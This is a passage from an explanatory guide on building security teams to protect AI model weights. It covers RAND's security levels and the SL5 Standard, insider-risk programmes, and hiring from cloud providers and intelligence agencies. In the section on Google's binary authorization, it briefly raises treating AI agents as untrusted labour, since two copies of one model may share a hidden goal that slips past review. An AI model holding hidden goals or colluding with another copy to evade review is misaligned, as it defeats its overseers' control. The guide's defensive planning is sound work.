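Weights are very large and most useful outputs are small, so a lab can restrict the total amount of data that leaves. At SL4, RAND suggests a yearly limit of about 5% of the weights' size, enforced by hardware such as cables that can't carry more. It advises labs to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are, because a compressed or partial copy could still be dangerous.

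In the example, 2 terabytes count as 200 gigabytes, and 5% of that is 10 gigabytes a year. This comes to about 27 megabytes a day for all 300 researchers together, or roughly six million tokens of plain text.

The manager should do this sum for each model. For a fully isolated network at SL5, RAND gives a limit of 50 gigabytes a month, or 600 gigabytes a year. That would be far too generous for this model if size were the only safeguard, but RAND also expects several people to review anything that leaves such a network. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets no figure and lists the right threshold as an open question. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others expected them to fail and severely harm legitimate work.

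#### Approval by two people

No single person should be able to change the code that guards the weights. RAND requires a second approver at SL3, and at SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that other staff have time to notice a malicious change. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires two people to approve any operation on the weights, including one from the most thoroughly vetted group of employees. A second approver adds little protection if they approve everything or don't understand the request.

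#### Attested hardware

When a server starts, each piece of software can check the next one's digital signature before running it. The server can also record what it ran and sign the record with a key that never leaves the chip. Another machine checks this record before sending the server anything sensitive. At SL4, RAND adds confidential computing, in which the chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that runs approved code. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, although the technology was not ready for production in 2024.

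The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes remaining gaps: Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and commercial products do not claim to resist physical attacks. Chip makers have to design such features in before they manufacture the chip, so a lab has to ask for them years before the chips go on sale.

#### Verified software builds

A build turns source code into a program a machine can run. Someone who tampers with this step can change the program without touching the code that reviewers read. Labs can defend against this by building software on isolated machines, signing the result and recording where each part came from. At SL4, RAND requires all software to meet level 3 of SLSA, an industry framework for such records. RAND warns that SLSA does not cover the outside components a program depends on and cannot show that the original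 code was harmless. Popular machine-learning software has so many outside components that RAND doubts it would pass a strict review.

#### Insider-risk monitoring

RAND recommends background checks for all employees at SL3, with extensive screening every six months for people who can access the weights. It also says staff should know how to report concerns. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of them, colleagues had noticed troubling behaviour before the arrest.

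The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sorts all posts into five sensitivity levels. People in middle-level posts must report foreign contacts, and those one level up must also give notice of travel. Those at the highest level accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Staff are formally rescreened only every 13 to 18 months, less often than RAND recommends for SL3, but closer monitoring in between partly makes up for this. The *SL5 Standard* concedes that private vetting has limits and that labs may need the government's help.

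#### Physical security

At SL3, RAND wants at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between any public space and the servers. At SL4, even two colleagues acting together should not be able to reach the machines without someone else's approval. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* borrows from the US rules for rooms that hold top intelligence secrets. It requires continuous walls, floors and ceilings; shielding against electromagnetic leaks; double doors that admit one person at a time; and a ban on wireless devices. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside.

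### Turning the controls into posts

Many controls need the same skills, so the manager does not need a separate post for each one. An engineer who understands how servers start up can handle attestation, firmware (the software built into hardware) and negotiations with chip makers. Other tasks are better given to different people. The person who tests a defence should not be the one who built it, and the person who makes copies of the weights should not be able to approve the copies alone.

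For the training cluster, the manager might arrive at these jobs:

| Job | What it covers in the example | Best-fitting background | Experience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security architect | Where the cluster's boundary runs; how the layers of defence fit together; who may grant exceptions | Frontier lab or hyperscaler | Experienced person only |
| Weight-access engineer | Storage, copies, and the tools through which researchers use the weights | Frontier lab | Experienced person, working with a research engineer |
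| Network engineer | Isolation of the cluster; limits on outgoing data | Hyperscaler | Experienced lead; juniors can maintain the rules |
| Identity engineer | Accounts, expiry of access, approval by two people | Hyperscaler | Experienced lead; juniors can review accounts |
| Hardware security engineer | Secure start-up, attestation, requirements for chip makers | Hyperscaler or chip maker | Experienced person only |
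| Build-security engineer | Signed software, records of its origin, outside components | Hyperscaler or large software company | Experienced lead; juniors can keep the inventory |
| Detection and response engineer | Logs, alerts and incidents, day and night | Hyperscaler or government cyber defence | Experienced person on call; juniors can sort alerts |
| Insider-risk investigator | Vetting, monitoring, interviews | Counterintelligence or corporate investigations | Experienced person for interviews and decisions |
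| Facility security manager | Doors, guards, shielding, inspection of devices | Government sites that handle classified material | Experienced person for the design; guards for daily work |
| Offensive tester | Attempts to defeat the other controls, with permission | Government cyber operations or vulnerability research | Experienced person only |
| Compliance specialist | Evidence for auditors and regulators | Audit or government standards | Experienced lead; juniors can gather evidence |

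Several of the jobs in the table need more than one person. For SL3, RAND asks for a security team of two dozen people or 5% of all employees, whichever is larger. For SL4, it puts the team at about 100 people or more. The 5% rule still applies at SL4, so the imaginary lab needs 150 security staff. At any lab with more than 2,000 employees, 5% comes to more than 100 people. RAND was writing in 2024, and a manager who copies the figure of 100 today may plan too small a team.

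RAND also specifies that one member of an SL3 team should have practical experience with capable state attackers, on either side. An SL4 team needs at least ten such people, and a significant number of top experts who can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Five labs at SL4 would therefore need at least 50 people with experience with state attackers. That is a small group compared with the labs' 500 or more security staff, but few employers outside government could have given them this experience.

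### How Anthropic divides the work

A guide for job candidates describes Anthropic's security teams in more detail than the company's individual job postings do. Because the guide is unsigned, it is safest to rely on it only where the postings agree. It lists teams for applications, infrastructure, software development, identity and secrets, shared security software, incident response, detection systems, operating systems and hardware, along with compliance and corporate IT.

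This is close to the table, with some differences. The application team checks products before launch and pays outside hackers who report flaws, which matters less for a cluster without customers. Another team writes software components that are secure by default, so other engineers can't easily make certain mistakes. The identity team also has to give accounts to AI agents that work alone for hours. The guide has no team for buildings and guards, though these may belong to another department.

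The postings confirm the hardware work and show that a large lab can divide the table's single hardware job into at least four. Anthropic's *Platform Hardware Security* is for an engineer to design secure start-up and attestation for many types of machine, at a salary of $405,000. Anthropic's *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) is for someone to look for flaws in the same systems, at $320,000 to $405,000. Anthropic's *Security Software Engineer, Platform Integration* is for a programmer to build the software that uses the evidence these machines produce. A manager at Anthropic leads engineers who work on firmware, operating systems and trusted hardware, and is responsible for the integrity of the machines that hold model weights.

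Insider risk is a separate profession. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* role pays $245,000 to $305,000 and calls for five to eight years in this or a related field, including three to five years conducting investigative interviews. The investigator must also analyse technical logs, and experience in counterintelligence or government work is a plus. Anthropic looks for at least eight years in audit and compliance for one compliance role, along with knowledge of the NIST catalogue on which the SL5 standard builds. Another Anthropic posting, at $300,000 to $320,000, lists a Top Secret clearance among the qualifications.

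For both hardware jobs, Anthropic prefers at least eight years in systems security, five of them close to the hardware. Previous work on AI infrastructure is the last item on both lists of preferred qualifications and isn't on either list of minimum qualifications. This supports 80,000 Hours' view that security skills are harder to acquire than the necessary AI knowledge. Postings describe an ideal candidate, though, and Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement.

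### Where inexperienced teams fail

Suppose the imaginary lab can't find experienced people and hires 150 talented graduates instead. They could do a lot of useful work, because RAND's lists are public and a careful beginner can encrypt a disk, remove old accounts or install updates on time. The graduates would have more trouble with decisions that can't be made by following a list.

One such decision is whether two defences are independent. RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each able to hold even if all the others fail. A beginner might count a locked storage system and a separate approval tool as two layers, but an experienced engineer would ask whether both rely on the same login service, in which case one failure could defeat both.

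A security team can also overlook some copies of the weights. RAND stresses that strong protection for one copy is useless if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. During training, the lab regularly saves the model's current state, called a checkpoint, so that it can restart after a breakdown. A late checkpoint is worth nearly as much as the finished model. A team that protects "the weights" but has never seen a training run may leave these files in ordinary backup storage.

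The security team also has to withstand pressure from colleagues. For example, a week before a deadline, the head of research might ask for an extra copy on a faster cluster for a few days. At SL4, RAND wants the security team to have what it calls "unreasonable" power to refuse such requests, and a veto over decisions about networks and products that could weaken security. A formal veto does not help much when a recent graduate holds it. An experienced engineer is more likely to refuse and to find another way for the researchers to meet their deadline.

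A team of AI specialists would have different weaknesses. They would probably spend much of their time on the model itself, for instance by training it to resist malicious inputs or adding filters to detect them. RAND includes such measures but considers them less reliable than most of its other measures, because the field is young. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* likewise says that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

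AI specialists may also trust a product label too readily. Attestation shows which software a machine is running, but that software can still have flaws. A chip sold with "confidential computing" may have no protection against someone who can open the server. In its posting for an offensive tester, Anthropic says that reporting a flaw is not enough. The engineer has to make sure the fix reaches the live systems and the flaw never comes back, which takes familiarity with how large systems change over the years.

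Only four of the eleven jobs in the table are for experienced people alone, and most of the others need one experienced lead, so the 150 people don't all have to be veterans. Less experienced staff are a good choice where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo, as with a badly written alert. Experience matters most where an error could stay hidden for years or lead to something irreversible, such as the theft of the weights.

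### What researchers' daily work changes

Security engineers who know nothing about AI research can also produce a bad plan. For example, they may design a cluster that looks excellent on paper but that researchers can't use. They then have to choose between stopping the research and granting so many exceptions that the design no longer protects much.

For example, a single test can exceed the daily limit of 27 megabytes, or about six million tokens, even though that is more than anyone could read in a day. If a researcher tests the model on 5,000 problems and it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning on each, the result is 50 million tokens, more than eight days' allowance for the whole lab. A network engineer who discovers this after installing the hardware may have to raise the limit until it provides little protection.

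Someone who knows how researchers run such tests would move the grading inside the cluster and let out only the scores and a small sample of answers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests similar methods, such as combining results or removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves. The acceptable method depends on the research. A team that studies the model's reasoning has to read it, so its members may need a workplace inside the protected area.

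Researchers often write code interactively. They run a few lines, look at the result, change something and run it again, perhaps dozens of times a day. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* bans this in the enclaves that hold the weights, where all code must be tested and signed before it runs. If signing takes an hour, a day's work could take a week. The standard therefore allows faster experimentation in other parts of the isolated network, including with less sensitive models. A designer who knows how researchers work would give them a small practice model there, so they can find most of their mistakes before submitting code for the real one.

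Some research needs closer access. RAND notes that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally gives the user full access to the weights, which breaks its rules for SL3. It offers labs three ways to replace such access:

- **Fixed functions:** researchers can only use operations that the security team has certified as hard to misuse, such as sending text in and getting text back.
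- **Free code with limited output:** researchers can run any code near the weights, but very little data can leave.
- **An isolated room:** researchers can work freely with the weights, but the computers have no outside connection and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

The imaginary lab could use all three. Most of its 300 researchers might need only the fixed functions, while a few dozen who study the model's internals would use the isolated room. RAND thinks good interfaces can greatly ease the conflict over how many people should have access to the weights. But the manager can't divide the researchers sensibly without knowing what each group does, and a function that seems harmless may reveal too much if someone uses it many times. For these reasons, the job of weight-access engineer best suits someone from a frontier lab.

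Security engineers also have to consider training speed. Anthropic expects its hardware security engineers to add controls without reducing training performance. If encryption between chips slowed the imaginary lab's training by 5%, a 100-day run would take about five days longer and cost correspondingly more. Researchers would notice, and their managers would ask to have the encryption removed.

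Research plans can affect the choice of building. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires each enclave to be in a single facility and prohibits direct network connections between enclaves, so staff would have to carry large transfers on encrypted disks. A lab that wants to train one model across several sites may find this unworkable, and the standard offers only speculative workarounds, such as synchronising the sites once a day by disk. The security architect needs to know about plans for multi-site training before the lab signs a lease.

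The same goes for rules about people. Thiergart argued that several standard government methods would not work at AI labs. Clearances take too long, and strict separation of information would slow research too much. Many technical staff in critical positions are not US citizens, and few leading engineers would move to a remote data centre. Thiergart advised adapting government methods where possible, inventing new ones where necessary, and building what the labs' own security leads say they need. The standard accordingly allows remote offices on its isolated network, in cities such as San Francisco, if they meet the same physical requirements as the data centre.

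Much of this knowledge takes little time to acquire. Before designing anything, the weight-access engineer could spend two weeks with the research teams and write down every task that touches the weights, what has to leave the cluster, how often, and how long the researchers can wait for it.

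## Hiring from cloud providers

Six of the eleven jobs in the imaginary lab's plan suit someone from a hyperscaler, where security engineers work at a scale few other employers can offer. Google starts more than 4 billion containers a week on Borg, its internal system for assigning programs to machines. (A container is a program packaged with everything it needs to run.) That is about 6,600 a second, too many for people to approve by hand. Security engineers working at this scale learn to turn their judgements about what is safe into rules that machines apply every time, without making thousands of colleagues wait.

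Security engineers at large cloud providers work on problems that most engineers elsewhere never face. A hyperscaler designs many of its own servers and rents them to strangers who may try to attack each other. Most requests inside its network come from programs rather than people, so the programs need identities and permissions too. A company with 200 servers can keep a list of its administrators, buy its machines from a manufacturer and trust that they start up correctly. Google and Amazon have each described one of their systems in detail, and an AI lab can use much of both designs.

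### How Google decides which programs may run

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a defence against insider risk. It is meant to stop any one employee, or anyone who has taken over an employee's account, from reaching users' data alone. A program goes through these steps:

1. **Review:** An engineer writes a change and at least one other engineer approves it. Most of Google's code is in a single repository, so there is one place to enforce this.
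2. **Build:** An isolated system that the engineers can't interfere with builds the program and issues a signed certificate, which lists the sources and settings and contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the result.
3. **Request:** Someone asks Borg to run the program under the identity of a particular service. The identity determines which data the program can reach.
4. **Check:** Borg compares the program with a policy that the service's owners wrote in advance. If it complies, Borg starts it and gives it credentials to prove its identity to other services. If it doesn't, Borg refuses, even when the person asking has permission to run programs for that service.
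5. **Recheck:** At least once a day, another process looks for running programs that no longer meet their policy and alerts the owners.

Engineers can override the check during an outage, but they have to give a reason. The central security team and the service's owners receive a notice, and the log points to a copy of the code.

At a lab, this kind of system would protect the weights instead of users' data. If only reviewed programs can run under the identity that reads the weights, someone who steals a researcher's password can't simply write a short program to copy them. SLSA, the framework that RAND recommends for software builds, grew out of the original system, and the guide for candidates at Anthropic lists the same kind of check among the tasks of the company's developer security team.

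The design also suits what Chaver calls untrusted AI labour, because it works the same way whether the author of the code is malicious, hacked or careless. A lab could treat an AI agent like an employee who must never act alone. It would have to choose the reviewer carefully, though, since two copies of one model may share a blind spot or a hidden goal.

Engineers who helped introduce the system at Google also know how to get other teams to adopt it, which is useful to a lab. Google writes that its success depended most on finding people in each product group to drive the change. It began with volunteers whose services would benefit immediately, and made the check compulsory only later. A lab's security team that starts by blocking everyone's programs will probably soon have to grant exceptions.

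The system has gaps. Google often can't apply the same review to changes that outside developers make to open-source software. It also says that human review before launch doesn't suit the "iterative development of machine learning code", for which it uses other controls that it doesn't describe. Much of a lab's work is this kind of development, so even the engineers who know the system best would have to redesign part of it.

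### How Amazon keeps its own staff out of its servers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, shares of a physical server that each behave like a separate computer. On a conventional server, the software that divides up the machine, called the hypervisor, also handles disks and networks, and administrators can log in to it. AWS (2024) has built all the virtual machines it has launched since the beginning of 2018 on a different design, the Nitro System. It moves most of these tasks to separate cards with their own processors. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains how such a server starts:

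1. A security chip on the main board holds the main processors in reset, so they can't run anything yet.
2. One of the cards, the controller, starts from code that the manufacturer fixed in its chip. It measures and verifies the software for the next stages of its own start-up.
3. If nothing has changed, the controller gets the keys to decrypt the rest of its software. If something has, that software stays encrypted and the server goes out of service.
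4. The controller verifies the firmware on the main board and tells the security chip to release the main processors.
5. The controller loads a fresh copy of the hypervisor, which has no network connection and no way for anyone to log in.

The controller is the server's hardware root of trust, the part that every later check depends on. It receives all commands from the rest of AWS, and related cards encrypt stored data and network traffic. The keys exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, where neither customers' programs nor AWS staff can reach them.

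AWS staff maintain these servers through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. They can't always investigate a subtle fault on the machine where it occurs, so they sometimes have to reproduce it with the customer on special test hardware. AWS says it therefore has to test more thoroughly before release. Engineers who have worked under these restrictions have experience running machines they can't look inside, which few people outside the hyperscalers have had to do.

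Most of this information comes from AWS, which sells the product. But *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation by an Amazon vice president, cites a 2023 review in which the security company NCC Group affirmed all of AWS's claims about the architecture. In 2026 AWS added a component that separates virtual machines from each other, with 330,000 lines of machine-checked mathematical proof that it does so correctly. This is unusually strong evidence for commercial software, but it can't rule out an attack on the underlying hardware.

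A lab can use the same approach to run a model on rented servers without letting the provider's staff copy the weights. In September 2025, AWS began offering attestation for ordinary virtual machines, including those with AI chips (AWS, 2025). The lab prepares an image, a complete copy of the software the machine should run, and records its fingerprint. It then encrypts the weights and sets AWS's key service to release the key only to machines running an image with that fingerprint. If someone adds a program that copies files, the fingerprint changes and the weights stay encrypted.

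Anthropic studied such designs with Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Anthropic's announcement, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, gives the security of model weights as one of the two main reasons to adopt the designs.

### What provider engineers still have to learn

Cloud providers developed these protections for ordinary processors, but AI models run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. Amazon says secure AI infrastructure also has to protect communication between the accelerators. Its enclaves, isolated environments for sensitive data launched in 2020, at first worked only on ordinary processors. Amazon's *AWS and NVIDIA Extend Collaboration to Advance Generative AI Innovation* describes a 2024 plan to pass the key to a model's encrypted weights from an enclave directly to an Nvidia chip. The partnership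 also included encrypting the links between chips and between servers, according to ITPro's *AWS customers will be able to build multi-trillion parameter LLMs*. Someone who left a large cloud provider's server team in 2022 may have missed this work on accelerators.

Training also changes the sensible response to a fault. When an ordinary cloud server fails its start-up check, the provider can remove it and move the customer's work to another. A training run may split one job across thousands of accelerators that wait for each other's results, so removing one server can halt the whole run until the lab restores the last checkpoint. The lab has to decide in advance which failed checks justify stopping a run, and an engineer from a cloud provider may never have had to make that decision.

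Cloud providers' strictest access rules work because staff don't need to see the data they protect. An AWS technician can replace a disk without knowing what is on it, but some researchers at an AI lab have to work on the model itself. Engineers from cloud providers who in their first month propose banning all access to the model are applying a rule that suited their old job but would prevent those researchers from working.

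Engineers from cloud providers may also lack the tools they are used to. Google's check was easier to introduce because most teams already used the same repository, build system and method of running programs. A lab may have machines at several providers and some of its own, with different tools for each. Anthropic's guide for candidates lists Google's and Amazon's clouds and the publicly available container system Kubernetes. OpenAI's *Principal Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* asks for people who can secure networks across several clouds and who have secured data centres from their construction onwards. Someone who spent ten years inside one provider may never have used a competitor's cloud, or even their own employer's cloud in the form customers use.

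### Who protects what on rented machines

The exact division of security work between a lab and its provider depends on the contract and the service, but it usually looks something like this:

| Part of the system | The provider's share | The lab's share |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Guards, repairs, firmware | Choosing the provider and asking for evidence |
| Separation from other customers | Hypervisor and network | Deciding whether to pay for machines or rooms of its own |
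| Identity | The service that enforces permissions | Deciding which people and programs get permissions |
| Storage and keys | Encryption and the key service | Limiting copies and setting the rules for releasing keys |
| Logs | Tools that collect them | Switching them on, reading them and responding |
| Software on the machines | Any standard images it supplies | Everything else, including the program that runs the model |

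A lab that rents the most secure servers available can still lose its weights through the parts of the system it manages itself. AWS keeps its own staff out of the lab's virtual machines, but the lab's administrators can still get in unless the lab blocks them too. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers with very sensitive data to remove all interactive access, include only trusted software, block network access with a firewall, make storage read-only and accept only authorised, logged commands. That work requires someone on the lab's side who understands the provider's design.

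NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers AI models that run on machines the model's owner doesn't control. The protection it describes stops a host administrator from reading the machine's memory, but it doesn't cover physical attacks, side channels (clues such as timing or power use), flaws in the program that runs the model, or a corrupt administrator who controls the release of keys. The cloud provider hires and supervises the technicians who could open a server, but the AI lab would suffer most of the loss if one of them stole the model's weights.

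Labs also have trouble finding out how well a provider does its share. Sara Ann Brackett, writing for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank (2026), found that cloud providers don't disclose all the flaws they can fix without customers doing anything. Microsoft and Google said in 2024 that they would publish the critical ones, but they decide for themselves which flaws are critical. Brackett concludes that AI companies can't demand transparency from the infrastructure providers they depend on. Newer providers that specialise in AI may also have less mature security teams than the hyperscalers, and a lab short of computing power may rent from them anyway.

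A former employee of a cloud provider can help a lab assess a provider's security because they know which questions to ask, such as who can sign new firmware or how long a failed server stays connected to the network. Without such a person, the lab may accept a certificate that covers a different part of the service.

### When a hire adds no skill

If a lab hires a firmware engineer from the provider whose servers hold its weights, it strengthens its own team but weakens the provider's, which it also relies on for security. Suppose five labs rent from a provider that has 12 engineers who can properly review its servers' start-up code. When one engineer moves to a lab, that lab probably gains more than it loses, since it may have had nobody with this skill before, but the other four labs become slightly less secure. If each lab hires two of the 12, the provider has two left to protect all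 five labs.

A cloud provider with thousands of engineers can train replacements more easily than a lab can. Some of the engineers who move may also have done little AI work in their old jobs, so the field gains their time even though the total number of security engineers stays the same. Such a move helps most when the lab's half of the security work is weaker than the provider's and the provider has many other engineers at the same level. It helps least when the engineer is one of a few specialists who maintain something several labs rely on.

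Labs recruit from the cloud providers they rent from. Anthropic keeps hiring infrastructure experts from Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic*). Its recruits also include Microsoft's president of AI platform and Meta's former head of data centre construction (Haranas, 2026, *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*). These people build and run infrastructure rather than secure it, so their moves don't show that security teams are losing staff at the same rate. But a lab that starts to run its own data centres takes over the security work its provider did, and will need security engineers to do it.

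Before hiring a specialist away, a lab could ask the provider to do the work. According to Wilson, AWS has written its ban on staff access into its service terms, and a lab that spends billions with a provider can presumably negotiate its own terms. An engineer who stays at the provider and adds a protection may help several labs at once. Funders who want more of these engineers would do better to pay to train juniors than to fund higher offers to the same veterans.

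### Leaders who have made the move

Jason Clinton became Anthropic's first chief information security officer (CISO) in April 2023, after more than a decade at Google. Much of his security experience there applies directly to a lab. He had most recently led security for the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser, focusing on defence against advanced persistent threats (patient, well-resourced attackers), according to his Databricks conference biography, *Jason Clinton*. He had also worked on build integrity for Google's ChromeOS operating system (SANS, *Jason Clinton*). Chrome's infrastructure team was working to ensure that no single person could secretly compromise a build, as Mukherjee (2021) explains in *The Chromium Chronicle #23*.

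Clinton is now deputy to Vitaly Gudanets, who took a less direct route to Anthropic. Hill reports in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that Gudanets spent over a decade at Google, ending as a vice president of security engineering, and then nearly four years as CISO of Netflix. Netflix runs largely on Amazon's cloud, so he has worked both for a cloud provider and for a large customer of one. A manager who considered only current hyperscaler employees would have missed him.

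John "Four" Flynn has been vice president of security at Google DeepMind since May 2024. He managed Google's security operations team from 2005 to 2011 and later worked at Facebook, Uber and Amazon, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*. At Google he co-founded the project that became BeyondCorp, which stopped giving employees access just because they were on the company's network. At Amazon he worked on the retail business rather than the cloud business, according to Black Hat's *Four Flynn* (2024). Flynn told SecurityWeek that he had taught himself about AI, largely in his spare time. He still had more to learn when he joined DeepMind, but a year later he felt comfortable with both security and research.

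A hyperscaler background isn't essential, even for leaders. Heise online's *From Palantir to OpenAI* reports that OpenAI hired Dane Stuckey as CISO from the data analysis company Palantir. The trade press rarely covers moves by anyone but senior managers, so all four of these people held senior management jobs when they moved. Their careers show that labs value this experience, but give little evidence of how often mid-career engineers move or how well they do afterwards.

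### Where to look and what to test

Many of the people who build a hyperscaler's defences are officially software or hardware engineers, so job titles are a poor guide to whom to recruit. At AWS, the Annapurna Labs team designs the Nitro hardware, and other dedicated teams write the firmware. At Google, the obvious teams to recruit from are those behind build systems, service identities and Borg. OpenAI's *Principal Software Engineer* gives login services, certificate systems and key management as examples of the experience the company wants for infrastructure security. People who advise a provider's customers are also worth considering for the lab's half of the work, since they know the products from the customer's side.

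The hiring manager should find out what a candidate personally did. Thousands of people have used Google's check on programs, but far fewer have designed a policy for it, and fewer still have had to persuade an unwilling team to adopt one. Candidates can usually discuss their work without revealing secrets, because both companies have published a lot about their systems.

The candidate guide for Anthropic gives engineers a coding test, a system design problem, a discussion of a project they choose, two days of online interviews and reference checks. A lab could use the design problem to find out whether the candidate can work without a hyperscaler's tools, with questions such as these:

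- A training run uses machines from two providers. How would you make sure that only approved programs can read its checkpoints?
- One server out of 5,000 fails its start-up check at three in the morning, and stopping the run would cost a day. What do you do, and what would you have arranged beforehand?
- A research team needs to run unreviewed code near the weights this week. What can you offer it?
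- You have two engineers and six months. Which parts of your old employer's system would you leave out?

Working Nomads' *Security Engineer*, a copy of an OpenAI advertisement, is for generalists and lists checkpoint encryption, network isolation, secret management and machine identity as typical projects. A hyperscaler might have an entire department for each of these. A candidate who has handled only one small part of one system may be excellent at it but still struggle in a team of ten.

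### What keeps people from leaving

Large technology companies give experienced engineers much of their pay in shares, handed over across several years, and engineers who leave early lose the shares they haven't yet received. Amazon has long used a schedule that gives new employees 5% of their shares after one year, another 15% after two, and then 20% every six months. An engineer with an $800,000 grant who leaves after two years has received $160,000 and gives up $640,000, if the share price hasn't changed. The next instalment is worth $160,000, so an engineer can gain by waiting a few months to leave. Google has paid out more of its grants in the early years, so its engineers have less to lose by leaving later, but both companies give valued staff new grants as the old ones run out.

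A lab can replace the shares a candidate would lose by leaving with a signing bonus or shares of its own. Otherwise, it can ask when the candidate's next shares vest and offer a start date just after that. Non-profits and governments may do better to approach people whose largest share grant has just finished vesting.

Two weeks' notice is customary in the United States. In Britain and much of Europe, senior engineers' contracts often require one to three months, and some employers make people spend this time at home on full pay. Engineers on US work visas need the new employer to file papers for them, and those waiting for permanent residence may have to repeat part of the process.

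Non-compete clauses, which forbid someone to work for a rival for a time after leaving, vary much more. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationwide in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. State law therefore still decides:

| Place | Position of a well-paid engineer |
|---|---|
| California | Almost all non-competes are void, including those signed in other states |
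| Washington State | Courts can enforce them against people above an earnings threshold, which senior engineers normally exceed, but presume that more than 18 months is too long; legislators have pursued a full ban |
| Virginia | The law protects lower-paid staff; courts can enforce narrow clauses against others |
| England | Courts enforce clauses that go no further than the employer's legitimate interests require |
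| Germany | Clauses can last up to two years if the employer pays at least half of the person's former pay |

The difference between California and Washington law on noncompete clauses matters because Google has its headquarters in California, while Amazon and Microsoft have theirs in Washington. Amazon has gone to court over such clauses, for instance in 2020 against a marketing executive who had left AWS for Google's cloud business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models, so an AI lab may count as a competitor, depending on the wording of the clause. A candidate in Seattle should have a lawyer read the contract before resigning.

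Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law apply even where non-competes don't. A former AWS engineer can use general skill in designing secure boot systems, but can't bring unpublished designs or a list of known weaknesses. If the lab rents from AWS, the engineer may know of a flaw that puts the lab's model weights at risk and not be allowed to disclose it. The lab can ask AWS to let the engineer discuss such flaws, preferably before the engineer starts.

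## Hiring from intelligence and cyber defence agencies

RAND wants an SL4 team to include at least ten people with experience of state attackers. Most will come from government, though some engineers at cloud providers have also defended against states. Those in the US government work mainly for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks; the CIA; the FBI, which investigates foreign spies; the armed forces; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies such as water utilities defend themselves. The NSA's counterparts include GCHQ in Britain and the Israeli army's Unit 8200.

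People with a "national security background" can have very different skills, and a lab could use both a CIA officer and an NSA engineer, but in different posts. The officer may have spent 15 years persuading foreign officials to hand over secrets without ever configuring a server, while the engineer may have written software for entering foreign networks and never interviewed anyone.

### How a state gets in and stays in

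An intelligence service that wants a particular model can spend years looking for a way to it. Against the imaginary lab with 3,000 employees, an operation might go like this:

1. The attackers list the people who can reach the weights, and the suppliers whose software or staff the lab lets in.
2. They enter through the weakest of these, perhaps the company that runs the payroll or an engineer's home computer.
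3. They steal passwords and move towards the training cluster with the lab's own administrative tools, so that they look like employees at work.
4. They set up several separate ways back in and leave some of them unused.
5. They copy data slowly, or wait until the next model finishes training.

Suppliers with weak security are a problem for the labs. The security company Cathedral took part in Anthropic's programme for finding flaws, according to 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Cathedral attacked the outside software that Anthropic used for personnel, customer management and IT, rather than Anthropic's own systems. In less than 12 hours, its AI agents reached meeting notes, salaries and internal messages about the most advanced models. Anthropic replied that the test affected only a limited number of systems, and no model weights or code. Someone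 who has planned intrusions for a government would probably have started with the same suppliers.

Experience of the fourth step matters most once defenders have found an intruder. A beginner deletes the malicious program straight away, which warns the intruders to switch to an entrance nobody has noticed. An experienced responder may first watch to work out how far the intruders have got, then close every entrance at once. But if the intruders are about to steal the weights, the responder has to cut the connection immediately.

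Defenders have much less time to decide how to respond to an intrusion than they used to. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (Otto, 2026) covers a talk by Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA from 2018 to 2024. Citing data from the security company CrowdStrike, Nakasone said that in 2018 intruders took hours to move beyond the first machine they compromised, but in 2025 they took an average of 29 minutes. Defenders used to aim to notice an attack within one minute, decide within ten and act within sixty. Someone who left government in 2018 may still understand what attackers want but badly underestimate their speed.

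### Catching spies, running secure buildings and testing defences

Counterintelligence staff try to work out whom a foreign service would recruit and how. Ma reports that Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach may begin at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely begins with a request for secrets. The warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business and requests to meet influential colleagues.

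Clues that an employee may be spying are often in different places. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he had used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out who was likely to meet its ministers. He was also in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, according to the filing. These are allegations, and an employee could have an innocent reason for searching for a travel plan, knowing an investor or entering a meeting room. An investigator has to connect search logs, door records and what colleagues have noticed, without treating everyone from one country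 as a suspect.

Since 2011, US agencies with classified networks have had to run insider-risk programmes, which President Obama ordered after an army analyst passed a huge number of documents to WikiLeaks. People who have run one know when a worrying event justifies opening a case, who may read an employee's messages, and how to keep evidence usable in court.

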